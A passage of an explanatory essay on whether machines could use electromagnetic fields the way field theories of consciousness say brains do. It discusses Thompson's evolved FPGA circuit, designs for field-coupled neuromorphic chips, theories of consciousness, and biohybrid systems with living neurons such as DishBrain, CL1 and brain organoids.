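The weights Mᵢⱼ depend only on the medium and the positions of the sources and receivers. After measuring them, engineers could model the field as a fixed layer and train the ordinary connections around it with a standard algorithm. The work on floating-gate arrays already includes crosstalk in its hardware model similarly.

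### Thompson's evolved circuit

McFadden's main precedent is an experiment at the University of Sussex, which he says may have inadvertently produced a field-sensitive circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, with no clock or external timing components. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

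Thompson started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. He loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how much its average output differed between the tones. A program bred the next generation mainly from the higher-scoring configurations, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked without visible errors, and he stopped the experiment at 5,000.

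Thompson held cells' outputs constant to find out which cells affected the circuit's performance, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well. The effect was small for most of these unconnected cells but severe for one.

According to McFadden, the Sussex team concluded that the circuit had probably used electromagnetic coupling. Thompson was more cautious, suggesting that the cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, possibly through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

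Thompson's later analysis of the circuit makes it less likely that the unconnected cells acted through a shared field. These cells all lay beside or along the path of signals whose delays were critical, and changing those delays in a simulation disturbed the output in much the same way as holding the cells fixed. The cells could still have influenced their neighbours through electrical coupling, but this looks more like crosstalk that fine-tunes the timing than a field that sums the activity of many cells.

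The circuit's main timing mechanism remained unexplained. All activity in the circuit stopped during each high input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The analysis ruled out self-heating, and the best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

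The experiment does show that evolution can exploit physical effects that designers normally exclude, but the result can be fragile. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Heating the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, changed which frequencies it could separate. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

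*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a second case from Sussex, this one involving a real electromagnetic signal. An evolved network of transistors picked up radio waves from nearby computers and used them. The field came from outside, so this is not a machine that uses its own field either.

Artificial evolution selects for any physical effect that improves a circuit's score, and that effect will often come from a nearby wire. To produce circuits that depend on a shared field, experimenters would have to reward circuits that work with the medium in place and fail when it is short-circuited.

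### What a working design would need

A quasi-static design would be closer to the brain than one based on McFadden's waves. A layer of conductive material would sit on top of a chip, between two insulating surfaces. Each silicon neuron would have a tall, thin contact, insulated except at its two ends. The neuron would use these ends like the paired nodes of the second resistive grid described earlier, adding current at one, withdrawing it at the other and responding to the voltage between them.

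If all the neurons are active together and point the same way, the voltage across the layer is

ΔV = nId/σ

where n is the number of neurons per unit area, I is the current from each, d is the thickness of the layer and σ is its conductivity. Braindrop has about 6,300 neurons per square millimetre. With that density, currents of 5 picoamperes and a layer 50 micrometres thick, a shift of 1 millivolt requires a conductivity of about 0.0016 S/m. Grey matter, at 0.4 S/m, would give only 4 microvolts, well below the 64 microvolts of thermal noise on a neuron's capacitor. The lightly doped silicon under a typical chip conducts even better than grey matter and would give less still. A slow, low-power chip therefore needs a medium much more resistive than brain tissue, though still several times more conductive than pure silicon.

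The medium must conduct electricity, because charge has to redistribute through it faster than the neurons' currents change. Redistribution takes roughly ε/σ, where σ is the medium's conductivity and ε is its permittivity, a measure of how much charge it stores in a given field. In a watery medium with a conductivity of 0.0016 S/m, this takes about half a microsecond, fast enough for neurons that work over milliseconds.

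A faster chip could use a more conductive medium. Charging the same capacitors a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the current, so the medium could have a conductivity of 1.6 S/m, close to that of the salt water in the body. Ions would then carry the current. The boundary at each metal contact would block any steady flow, but a contact 10 micrometres square has a capacitance of about 20 picofarads, enough for brief currents that soon reverse.

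Thickness also determines how many neurons share the field. In a layer like this, the voltage at one contact depends mainly on neurons no farther away than about the layer's thickness. That is around 50 neurons in a layer 50 micrometres thick, and would be almost 20,000 in a layer 1 millimetre thick, which is roughly the height of a pyramidal cell. The thicker layer would also give 20 times the voltage for the same current, but its contacts would have to be 1 millimetre tall and only about 13 micrometres apart, which would be extremely difficult to make.

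The receiving elements must also be close to their switching thresholds. A 1-millivolt shift could move a slow silicon neuron's next spike by half a millisecond, but it would not change an ordinary logic gate's output. McFadden's interaction layer would therefore work better with analog neurons or sensitive comparators than with conventional logic. Differential signalling would help these components reject interference.

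Each of these requirements can be met, but together they leave a designer little freedom. Neurons with larger currents produce a stronger shared signal but charge faster, which reduces the effect of a given voltage shift on their timing. More sensitive elements respond more strongly to the medium, but also to stray signals.

### Measuring the field in a machine

McFadden presents his criterion, a field strong enough to influence neurons, as an advantage over theories with ill-defined thresholds. But the figure of 2 to 4 V/m for brains would be useless if applied directly to machines, because even an ordinary 1.5-volt battery has an average field of about 30 V/m between its ends.

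Percy and colleagues instead ask whether the field alters any component that affects the machine's output. The field strength needed depends on the distance over which the component senses voltage. The voltage of a pyramidal cell's body shifts by 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts per V/m, as if the cell body sensed the field over 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. A field of 2 to 4 V/m therefore shifts it by 0.2 to 0.8 millivolts. For the same shift, a transistor that sensed the field over 50 nanometres would need 4,000 to 16,000 V/m, while the contacts in the 50-micrometre layer would need only 4 to 16 V/m.

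Percy and colleagues suggest two ways to map a machine's field. Probes with three perpendicular sensors could measure the electric and magnetic fields in every direction, giving six numbers at each point. Percy and colleagues acknowledge that these probes would need to be smaller and disturb the field less. Alternatively, researchers could enter the machine's design into a full-wave simulation, which divides space into small cells and calculates how the fields in them change over time.

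Mapping a single plane of a 1-centimetre chip at 1-micrometre intervals would require 100 million points. Full-wave simulation is limited instead by its time steps, which must be shorter than the time light takes to cross a cell. With 1-micrometre cells, simulating one millisecond would take about 500 billion steps. Full-wave simulation suits the high-frequency waves in McFadden's design, but a slow neuromorphic chip needs a quasi-static simulation, which can take much longer steps.

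Neither method by itself shows that the field affects the hardware. To show that, researchers would have to change the field at a component while keeping the signals on its wires the same, and see whether the component behaves differently.

Some existing hardware might already pass this test. Crosstalk in floating-gate arrays changes the weights that determine the array's output. If the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit acted through capacitance, they would pass too. The test would also include the intended field inside every transistor unless it excluded fields that are part of a component's normal operation.

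CEMI would also have to specify how to measure the field's complexity. Percy and colleagues list several candidates. Spatial Shannon entropy is high when the field takes many different values across space, and sample entropy is high when the signal is hard to predict from its own past. A third candidate is the richness of the field's frequencies and how they are linked across time and space. The theory might instead require a particular spatial structure.

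The choice between spatial entropy and sample entropy could change how a machine is judged. A chip that repeats one complex pattern on every clock cycle could have high spatial entropy but a sample entropy of nearly zero. Thermal noise would score highly on both, although it encodes nothing. McFadden would exclude noise because he requires the information to correlate with the outside world. But the fields around a processor running a language model correlate with the text it receives, so his case against conventional computers would depend on those fields having almost no effect on the processor's logic.

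CEMI therefore needs a condition that links complexity to influence, because a machine's field could be complex without affecting its output, while a simpler field could have a large effect. One possibility is to require that the complex pattern itself affect the output. Researchers could test this in the layered design by recording the field while the machine performs a task, then disconnecting the neurons' currents from the medium. Outside electrodes would play back either the recorded field or a version with the same strength and frequencies but with the positions scrambled. If the machine performed equally well with both, the spatial pattern would not matter to the task. If only the original restored its performance, the machine would be using information in that pattern.

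## Whether wired or calculated coupling is equivalent to a field

Suppose that two neurons fire regularly, with no synapse or gap junction between them, and that each spike in one brings the other's next spike forward slightly. The same shift could arise in three ways:

- **Fluid:** the neurons lie side by side in conductive fluid, and each responds to the other's electric field.
- **Resistor:** the neurons sit in separate dishes, and a resistor connects their interiors through fine electrodes.
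- **Chip:** the neurons sit in separate dishes, and a digital chip reads their voltages, calculates how each would have affected the other through a field, and injects matching currents.

Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulated the first arrangement with two Purkinje cells that initially fired 5 milliseconds apart. When the places where their spikes begin were 1 micrometre apart, the cells synchronised in about 8 seconds. At 5 micrometres, their spikes settled about 1 millisecond apart. Halving the conductivity of the fluid reduced the synchronisation time from about 8 seconds to a little over 3, and at a tenth of the normal conductivity the cells were almost synchronised after five spikes.

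Physiologists can already apply calculated coupling, like that on a chip, to a living neuron with a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads the neuron's voltage and injects a calculated current within a fraction of a millisecond.

### How closely the couplings can match

A resistor that reproduces the effect of a spike is usually inaccurate in other ways. It passes current whenever the voltages of the two neurons it connects differ, whereas a neuron's effect on the fluid depends on the current crossing its membrane. If one neuron rests 5 millivolts above the other, hardly any net current crosses either membrane, so neither disturbs the other through the fluid. The resistor would pass a steady current and pull the two voltages together. A capacitor in series would block that current, but the circuit would still leave out the neurons' shapes and orientations.

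The chip can come closer because a program can apply any rule its designers can write down. But it must calculate the currents rather than replay them, since functionalists count two systems as equivalent only if they would also behave alike in circumstances that never arise. A recording of the right pulses would produce the right spike times once, then fail as soon as either neuron received different input.

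### Software that includes the coupling

Many programs calculate the neurons' activity first and the field afterwards, so the field cannot move a spike. Shifman and Lewis (2019), in *ELFENN*, describe a program that closes the loop. It divides each neuron into short compartments and adds a current between neighbouring compartments i and j:

I_eph = (V_out,j − V_out,i)/R_ij

V_out is the potential just outside a compartment, and R_ij is the resistance inside the cell between the two compartments. If the outside potential is the same everywhere, the added current is zero. The outside potentials and the membrane currents depend on each other, so the program has to solve for both together.

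Shifman and Lewis tested the program on seven parallel axons firing at slightly different rates. The axons' spikes locked together more strongly as the conductivity of the fluid fell. But the two cases of locking they show in detail used conductivities of 0.0025 and 0.0005 S/m, which are 1/20 and 1/100 of the lowest estimate they cite for the central nervous system.

In *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015) used a simpler model that treats both the neurons and the fluid as one-dimensional. They applied it to neurons in the auditory brainstem that detect when two inputs arrive together, and found that ephaptic effects of about a millivolt could change which inputs made them fire. Coupling in the model grows with κ = ρδ/(1 − δ), where ρ is the ratio of the fluid's resistivity to the cell interior's, and δ measures how densely the neurons are packed. Raising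 δ from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples κ.

A still cheaper model reduces each neuron to a point. Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model*, use the equation

C dV/dt = (V − V_r)(V − V_t)/[R(V_t − V_r)] + I₀ − I_out/(4πσrR)

C and R are the membrane's capacitance and resistance, V_r is the resting voltage, V_t is the threshold and I₀ is a steady injected current. The first term on the right returns the voltage to rest if it is below threshold and drives it up into a spike if it is above. The last term is the potential of a point source, I_out/(4πσr), divided by the membrane resistance. The model reproduced the phase lag between field and membrane voltage in the 2011 slice experiments to within 10 degrees at four frequencies from 1 to 100 hertz. But it treats the neuron as a point with no length, so a steady, uniform potential outside the model neuron has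 a lasting effect that it would not have on a real one.

Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Can ephapticity contribute to brain complexity?*, then built networks of such neurons, most with 100 neurons. Synapses connected some of the neurons, and an ephaptic term that weakened with distance connected every pair. They measured the complexity of the average voltage with multiscale entropy, which combines sample entropy over a range of time scales. They report that ephaptic coupling, which they put at about a thousandth of the strength of the synapses, raised complexity by 7 to 13 percent.

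The coupling made the average voltage more complex when synapses were weak, made no significant difference at an intermediate synaptic strength, and lowered complexity when synapses were strong. Greater complexity in the average voltage is not evidence of better memory or richer experience.

The simulation cannot show that a field achieves something wires could not. In its equations, the ephaptic influence of one neuron on another is proportional to the difference between their voltages, just as the current through a resistor is proportional to the voltage difference across it. The 7 to 13 percent figure therefore applies as much to neurons that are all connected by weak resistors as to neurons coupled through fluid.

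### The cost of the calculation

If each of N neurons affects all the others, there are about N² influences to calculate at every step. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 steps a second, that is roughly 10 billion multiplications a second, which a modern graphics processor can easily do. A million neurons would need a million times as many multiplications.

Detailed neuron models reach the limit sooner because every compartment affects every other. Shifman and Lewis note that the work grows in proportion to the number of compartments, n, without ephaptic coupling and to n² with it. Their program can exhaust 8 gigabytes of memory at 2,000 to 3,000 compartments.

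Standard methods avoid most of the N² terms. One treats a distant cluster of sources as a single source, as astronomers do when simulating the gravity of many stars. The number of terms then grows roughly as N log N, so a million neurons require tens of millions of terms instead of a trillion. Another method solves Poisson's equation on a mesh, where each point interacts directly only with its neighbours. *Dense cell-by-cell systems of PDEs* (2024) formulates the problem for N cells as N + 1 such equations, one for the inside of each cell and one for the surrounding fluid, coupled at the membranes.

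The fineness of the mesh is then the main reason the simulation takes so much computation. *Modeling and simulation of electrodiffusion in dense reconstructions of cerebral tissue* (Herlyng, Causemann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs cubes of mouse visual cortex from electron microscope images. A cube 10 micrometres across, containing parts of 500 cells, needed about 8 million mesh elements. At that density, a cubic millimetre would need about 8 trillion.

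Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for whole brain emulation gave each cube of that size one set of values. Herlyng and colleagues' model calculates the field and also tracks sodium, potassium and chloride. The right level of detail probably lies between the two and depends on the tissue. A coarse grid may be enough for the broad fields of the cortex, but it would miss the difference between 1 and 5 micrometres that affected the simulated Purkinje cells.

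### What each view concludes

Suppose the match is exact, and a whole brain uses one of the three couplings in place of its normal ephaptic coupling while its synapses keep working. Would its experience continue? Supporters of each view do not seem to have discussed this example, so the answers below follow from each view's general claims.

| View | Fluid | Resistors | Chip | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
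| McFadden's field theory | Yes | No | No | Whether a shared field carries the information and influences the neurons |
| Pockett's field theory | Yes, with the right charge pattern | No, unless the pattern remains | No, unless the pattern remains | The arrangement of charge in space |
| Large-scale rhythms | Yes | Probably | Probably, while the neurons are living cells | Whether the system physically has the rhythms |
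| Functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the causal organisation is the same |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Probably | Depends on the chip's wiring | The physical cause-effect structure |

The resistors are a difficult case for McFadden because current flows through a resistor due to an electric field inside it. He therefore cannot say that the wired brain has no fields, only that its fields are separate, each confined to one connection. But a resistive grid joins many neurons through one network, and modellers often use such a grid to represent the fluid. As the mesh becomes finer, its voltages approach those in a continuous conductor. McFadden would need to say how fine the mesh must be before many small fields count as one, or accept that fields can be more or less unified.

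For Pockett, matching the spike times would be beside the point, since only the pattern of charge counts.

Godfrey-Smith does not claim that two systems doing exactly the same things, internally and externally, could differ in consciousness because of their materials. Identical spike times would not be enough for him to conclude that two systems are alike in consciousness, because a resistor and a processor do different things internally. But if living neurons keep their membranes and rhythms, replacing one weak influence between them removes little that his view requires.

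People who think consciousness needs analog processing would distinguish between the resistor and the chip, because the current through the resistor grows with the voltage difference it represents, while the chip stores that difference as digits. Campero and colleagues point out that what matters is whether the brain's analog processes merely carry out a function that a digital system could also perform. Analog devices can solve some differential equations that digital ones cannot, but nobody has shown that the brain relies on any of them.

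### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states. A quantity called Φ measures how integrated this cause-effect structure is. Two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs but have different values of Φ.

Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three circuits, each made of three on-off units. Every circuit switches on its output after eight input pulses and passes through the same sequence of overall states. But the units are wired differently, so one circuit has a high Φ, another has a lower one, and the third splits into two smaller systems that each have a low Φ. A circuit with no feedback has a Φ of zero, even though such a circuit can reproduce any relation between inputs and outputs.

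Under IIT, it should not matter in itself whether the two neurons influence each other through fluid or a resistor, since each affects the other directly in both cases. But a chip might couple them in only one direction. If nothing else linked the neurons, the pair would then have no feedback and a Φ of zero.

A chip that works in both directions is harder to judge. Chalmers has asked why IIT holds that an ordinary computer could not be conscious, since it can run a program with the same structure as a system whose Φ is above zero. Campero and colleagues answer that a program's parts affect one another only through the underlying hardware, such as a processor that handles instructions one after another, so Φ remains low at every level of description.

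By that reasoning, one processor that calculates every coupling in turn would be a poor substitute for the fluid. A chip with a separate circuit for each pair of neurons might do better, even if those circuits were digital. But the neurons and synapses would still be physical in either case, so replacing a weak coupling might change the brain's Φ only a little. Nobody can check this directly, because calculating Φ exactly is impractical for all but very small systems.

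### Modelled rhythms and real ones

Godfrey-Smith argues that a computer can represent a brain rhythm in its calculations without having that rhythm. A program might store a number that rises and falls between −70 and −60 ten times per simulated second. The memory cells holding the number switch between two fixed voltages, and nothing in the machine has to oscillate smoothly ten times a second. If the program runs at half of real-time speed, the modelled rhythm is still 10 hertz in simulated time, but the number completes only five cycles per real second.

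He thinks the spiking network is the part of a brain that can most readily be transferred to a computer, where it can have "a kind of physical reality" in the hardware. He objects to treating diffuse rhythms the same way.

Functionalists can reply that the chip in the example does more than represent an influence. The current it injects charges a real membrane and changes when the neuron spikes, however anyone interprets the chip's numbers. If many living neurons synchronised through such currents, their rhythm would consist of actual ions crossing membranes.

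This is a good reply to the claim that a calculated influence has no physical effect. It does not answer McFadden or Pockett, who think the field itself has the experience. It is also weaker if the chip calculates the neurons as well as the coupling, because then there are no living membranes for the influence to act on. Functionalists must also claim that calculated spikes are enough if they stand in the right causal relations.

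A common objection to that claim is that simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet. The usual reply is that simulating an addition still produces a real sum. These analogies help only if we already know whether experience is more like a storm or a sum.

Another objection is that what a chip computes depends on how people label its voltages. Campero and colleagues describe a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1, but OR if 5 volts means 0. If all computation were like this, a modelled rhythm would exist only for someone who read the numbers in the right way. Chalmers and others reply that the causal pattern among a system's physical states, including what would have happened with other inputs, determines what it computes.

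The two uses of the chip also differ in timing. A chip coupled to living neurons has to keep pace with them, but a complete simulation can run at any speed. Shiller asks what would happen to an experience if someone paused the program halfway through for 1,000 years. Functionalists could answer that correct timing is part of the computation, but they would then give up some of the independence from hardware that first made their view attractive.

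### What experiments could narrow

Experiments could test how closely wired and calculated coupling match a field. Researchers could give pairs of neurons the same varied inputs while coupling them through a field, resistors or a calculation, and compare their spikes. They could then repeat the test with larger groups in which position and orientation matter. If resistors failed to reproduce the field's effect on spiking and a detailed calculation succeeded, functionalists would agree that the resistors were not equivalent to the field. If even the best calculation failed, it would be missing something that affects neurons, and the size of the error would show how much.

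The same experiments could test whether a group of neurons keeps its large-scale rhythms when a chip replaces the field. If the rhythms changed greatly, Godfrey-Smith would have a reason to doubt the substitute, and functionalists would have to accept that reason too. For IIT, researchers could calculate Φ for very small versions of each circuit to see whether the chip's wiring lowers it.

If the neurons behave identically, a person with any of the three couplings would give the same reports, so the problem with Chalmers's switching experiment returns. Evidence from ordinary brains could still make one theory more credible than another, for instance if Φ predicted loss of consciousness better than synchrony or field strength did. But applying that theory to the chip would assume that what accompanies experience in a brain also produces it in a machine.

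## Computers that contain living neurons

Some computers, called biohybrid systems, use living neurons as working parts. The neurons sit in conductive fluid and produce an electric field whenever they are active, so these systems do not need to imitate the field. But a dish of neurons lacks the layered structure that makes the cortex's field strong, so its field may be too weak to affect the cells.

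### How neurons become part of a computer

Most biohybrid systems grow neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip with small metal contacts that can record voltages and deliver current. The human neurons usually come from induced pluripotent stem cells, which biologists make by returning adult skin or blood cells to a state from which they can become almost any cell type. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, divide the operation of such a system into four steps:

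1. **Encoding:** software turns information about a task, such as the direction of a target, into electrical pulses at particular electrodes.
2. **Response:** the neurons fire in a way that depends on the pulses, their synapses and their own recent activity.
3. **Decoding:** software counts the spikes in different regions of the array and converts the counts into an action.
4. **Feedback:** the software delivers further pulses that depend on whether the action succeeded.

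The action also changes the next stimulus, which closes the loop. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the software's rules stay fixed during each trial, so any learning must occur in the cells.

### Pong in a dish

The best-known biohybrid system is DishBrain, from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues used it to make cultures of mouse or human cortical neurons play a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). *Playing Brains*, an analysis of the work's ethics, reports that each culture had about a million cells.

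Pulses at eight electrodes represented the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses. Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should come to avoid misses because unpredictable pulses follow them.

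Rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five. They did not lengthen in dishes without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, or in simulations where random noise moved the paddle. In a second experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve.

Cultures of human neurons initially performed worse than the dishes without cells but later did better than every control group. Part of their improvement was therefore a recovery from a poor start. In the second experiment, performance did not improve significantly over three days of testing. The cultures seem to have adapted within a session, but there is no clear evidence that they kept what they learned.

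### The CL1 and HIVE

Cortical Labs began selling a successor, the CL1, in 2025. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the CL1 contains about 800,000 human neurons and 64 electrodes. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* cites a newspaper figure of at least 200,000 neurons per unit.

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, used the CL1 to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The stimulus indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). The agent could move forward or turn either way. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings, using 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours, and 12 of the combinations consistently produced learning. With the best settings, cultures scored 18 to 25 percent higher than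 a standard learning program, a deep Q-network (DQN), that had practised for the same number of moves.

The DQN was a weak opponent. Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* reports that it had only eight artificial neurons and that, with up to 200 times more practice, it reached 75 percent of the maximum score. The result is evidence that the cultures learn from few moves, but not that they play well. A program that simply turned towards the smell would not need to learn.

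Choosing the best of 1,296 combinations also favours lucky results. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the shortlisted settings on different cultures. But when they analysed learning rates, they compared the top and bottom 1 percent of configurations by performance, so selection alone could produce some of the difference.

In late October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1 units. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* reports that linking seven units raised symbol-recognition accuracy from about 80 to 99 percent. On a grid task, the best single unit scored 40 percent of the maximum, several units choosing moves together scored about 70 percent, and groups with specialised roles scored about 80 percent.

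These are preliminary company results, and much of the improvement could come from voting. If seven units each choose correctly between two options 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97 percent of the time. Because the units share no fluid, they can influence each other only through digital electronics, so HIVE has 15 separate fields rather than one large one.

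In August 2026, the National University of Singapore, Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne unveiled a rack of 20 CL1 units. According to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), nobody has published benchmarks comparing the rack with ordinary servers. Each unit uses about 25 watts, slightly more than a human brain, which has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons.

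### Organoids that process signals

Other systems use brain organoids, small balls of neurons and supporting cells grown from stem cells. In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University described Brainoware, which uses an organoid for reservoir computing. In this method, a signal disturbs a complex system, called the reservoir, and a conventional program learns to interpret the response.

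Brainoware learned to identify which of eight people had spoken a Japanese vowel. Its accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 percent with training, but did not improve when a drug blocked changes in the synapses, which suggests that the organoid itself adapted. An ordinary computer made the final classification, and conventional software can do the whole task more accurately.

The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out access to organoids over the internet. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) reports that FinalSpark's organoids can survive for more than 100 days. The platform holds 16 organoids at a time. Each is about half a millimetre across and has roughly 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes.

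In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers converted signals from a touch sensor into pulses and used the organoids' responses to identify Braille letters. One organoid gave an average accuracy of 61 percent, and combining three raised it to 83 percent. The organoids received no feedback to learn from, so the experiment tested only how distinctly they responded to different letters.

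### How strong the fields are

No published study appears to report the endogenous field strength in a flat culture or an organoid in volts per metre. The most useful recordings are in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues, 2022). They placed organoid slices half a millimetre thick on arrays of 26,400 electrodes and found theta rhythms (4 to 8 hertz) in the local field potential. In four organoids, an average of 28 percent of the neurons tended to fire at a particular phase of the rhythm. Drugs that blocked synapses and spikes abolished the field potential, which confirms that neural activity produced it.

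As in an intact brain, this phase preference could come entirely from synapses, so it does not show that the field influenced the neurons.

Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported in 2019 that the activity of cortical organoids increased over ten months. *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy* describes how the phase of slow oscillations in these organoids modulated faster ones. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* mentions a suggested similarity to the EEG of preterm babies. The similarity is in patterns over time, not in the strength of the field. An electrode touching an organoid can detect a rhythm that would be far too weak and local to reach the scalp from inside a head.

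The field's strength depends on how steeply the potential changes with distance. Ruffini and colleagues give a threshold of 0.5 V/m for slices of cortex. A field of that strength would require a potential difference of 250 microvolts across a half-millimetre organoid slice. A difference of 30 microvolts, which is plausible but has not been measured, would produce a field of 0.06 V/m and shift the voltage of a cell body by about a hundredth of a millivolt.

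Existing recordings could provide a better estimate of the field. The electrodes in Sharf and colleagues' arrays are less than 20 micrometres apart, so dividing the voltage difference between nearby electrodes by their separation would give the field along the surface. They also inserted a long probe into three whole organoids, and its recordings could provide the same information at different depths.

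### Why a dish is not like the cortex

Neurons in a culture grow in many directions instead of lining up like pyramidal cells, and this limits their combined dipole more than their number does. For 10,000 cells active together, it typically cuts the dipole to about a hundredth of what aligned cells would produce. If all the neurons in a CL1 sat above its 8-square-millimetre array, there would be about 100,000 per square millimetre, similar to the number beneath each square millimetre of human cortex.

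Neurons in young tissue also tend to have shorter dendrites than mature pyramidal cells. This weakens ephaptic coupling in two ways, because cells with short dendrites produce small dipoles and respond weakly to fields. Sharf and colleagues found that theta rhythms in different parts of an organoid were often out of phase, so their fields would partly cancel.

In a flat culture, current can also spread into the fluid above the cells. Culture medium has a conductivity of about 1.5 S/m, several times that of grey matter. The chip's insulating surface partly compensates by preventing current from spreading downwards. Even so, a 1-nanoampere source on the surface produces a field of about 0.04 V/m 50 micrometres away, compared with 0.1 V/m in the brain-tissue example at the start.

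Local effects could still be stronger than those of the average field. Some nerve fibres in Sharf and colleagues' organoids ran parallel, and neurons arranged like the spokes of a wheel could produce a strong field within their own layer that almost cancels outside it. Two cells that nearly touch may also affect each other strongly, as in Jæger and Tveito's simulation of Purkinje cells. These would be interactions between neighbours rather than a field spanning the whole organoid.

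No one seems to have tested ephaptic coupling directly in organoids. *Biotechnical Multiscale Engineering of Scaffolds for Stem Cell and Organoid Research* argues that researchers need experimental organoids to test and improve models of field potentials. It also proposes using electric feedback fields to guide stem cell development and support signalling between neurons.

### Electrodes already use fields

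The electrodes in these systems sit outside the cells and already influence them through an electric field in the fluid. Ye and colleagues note that electrical stimulation and ephaptic coupling share biophysics, and *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields* gives cochlear and retinal implants as other examples.

The pulses probably produce a much stronger field than the organoid itself does. Zhou and colleagues' best settings used 2.5 microamperes, which in culture medium produces a field of about 100 V/m at 50 micrometres from the electrode and 1 V/m at 500 micrometres. But each phase of the pulse lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond, so most membranes have little time to charge. Only cells or axons close to the electrode are likely to fire directly.

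This is field stimulation, but it does not give the electronics field-level coupling. Separate wires connect the electrodes to the control circuits, and software sets the current at each electrode. A pulse from one electrode creates a voltage at others through the fluid, but designers treat this as an artefact and try to remove it. The tissue meets the first three of the four conditions for field-level coupling by volume conduction, but no one has measured the strength of any feedback on its neurons.

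The CL1's software also uses very little of what the electrodes detect. It receives the time and location of each spike but not the slow field potential, so any effect of that potential on the computation would occur inside the culture.

### The dispute over sentience

Kagan and colleagues call their cultures sentient because the cultures meet their definition of the word, "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and others objected in the same journal to the claims of sentience and intelligence. Kagan's group replied that it had defined its terms.

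The definition is too broad to settle whether a culture feels anything. The DQN in the grid experiment also receives sensory signals and adapts its responses, so it arguably meets the definition. In ordinary use, "sentient" implies a capacity for feeling, and learning to return a ball is weak evidence of that.

Theories of consciousness give different reasons for caution. A field of 0.06 V/m would be far below the 2 to 4 V/m that Percy and colleagues give for McFadden's theory, though McFadden could argue that it still affects neurons close to threshold. A flat culture has no obvious way to produce the layered charge pattern in Pockett's theory. An organoid with cortex-like layers would be a better candidate under that theory, even if its field had no effect on its neurons.

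Functionalists would not consider a culture of neurons more likely to have a mental life just because it is alive. To them, its ability to select among three movements is little evidence of a rich mental life, although its internal activity may be more complex than its task.

On Godfrey-Smith's view, these systems give more reason for concern because they have real membranes and, in some organoids, large-scale rhythms. In 2023 he said that organoids "may pose practical problems for us quite soon", and that hybrids may too once they contain enough neural tissue. He did not say how much would be enough. The CL1 has about four times as many neurons as his estimate for a fruit fly, but a fly's brain has specialised circuits, and the fly has a body with senses.

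An isolated organoid cannot sense or act, so it lacks the point of view that Godfrey-Smith also considers important. Connecting it to a simulated world could begin to give it one. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes research at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on goal-directed behaviour in organoids that receive feedback. Such systems could have rudimentary forms of both features he considers important.

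### Testing whether the fields do any work

Researchers could first test whether an organoid's own field is strong enough to shift its spikes. They would record the theta field, block the synapses, and replay the field at its natural strength from electrodes outside the tissue. Some neurons should remain active, because blocking the main synaptic receptors reduced spiking by an average of 72 percent in Sharf and colleagues' experiments. If those neurons followed the replayed field, synapses could not explain the effect.

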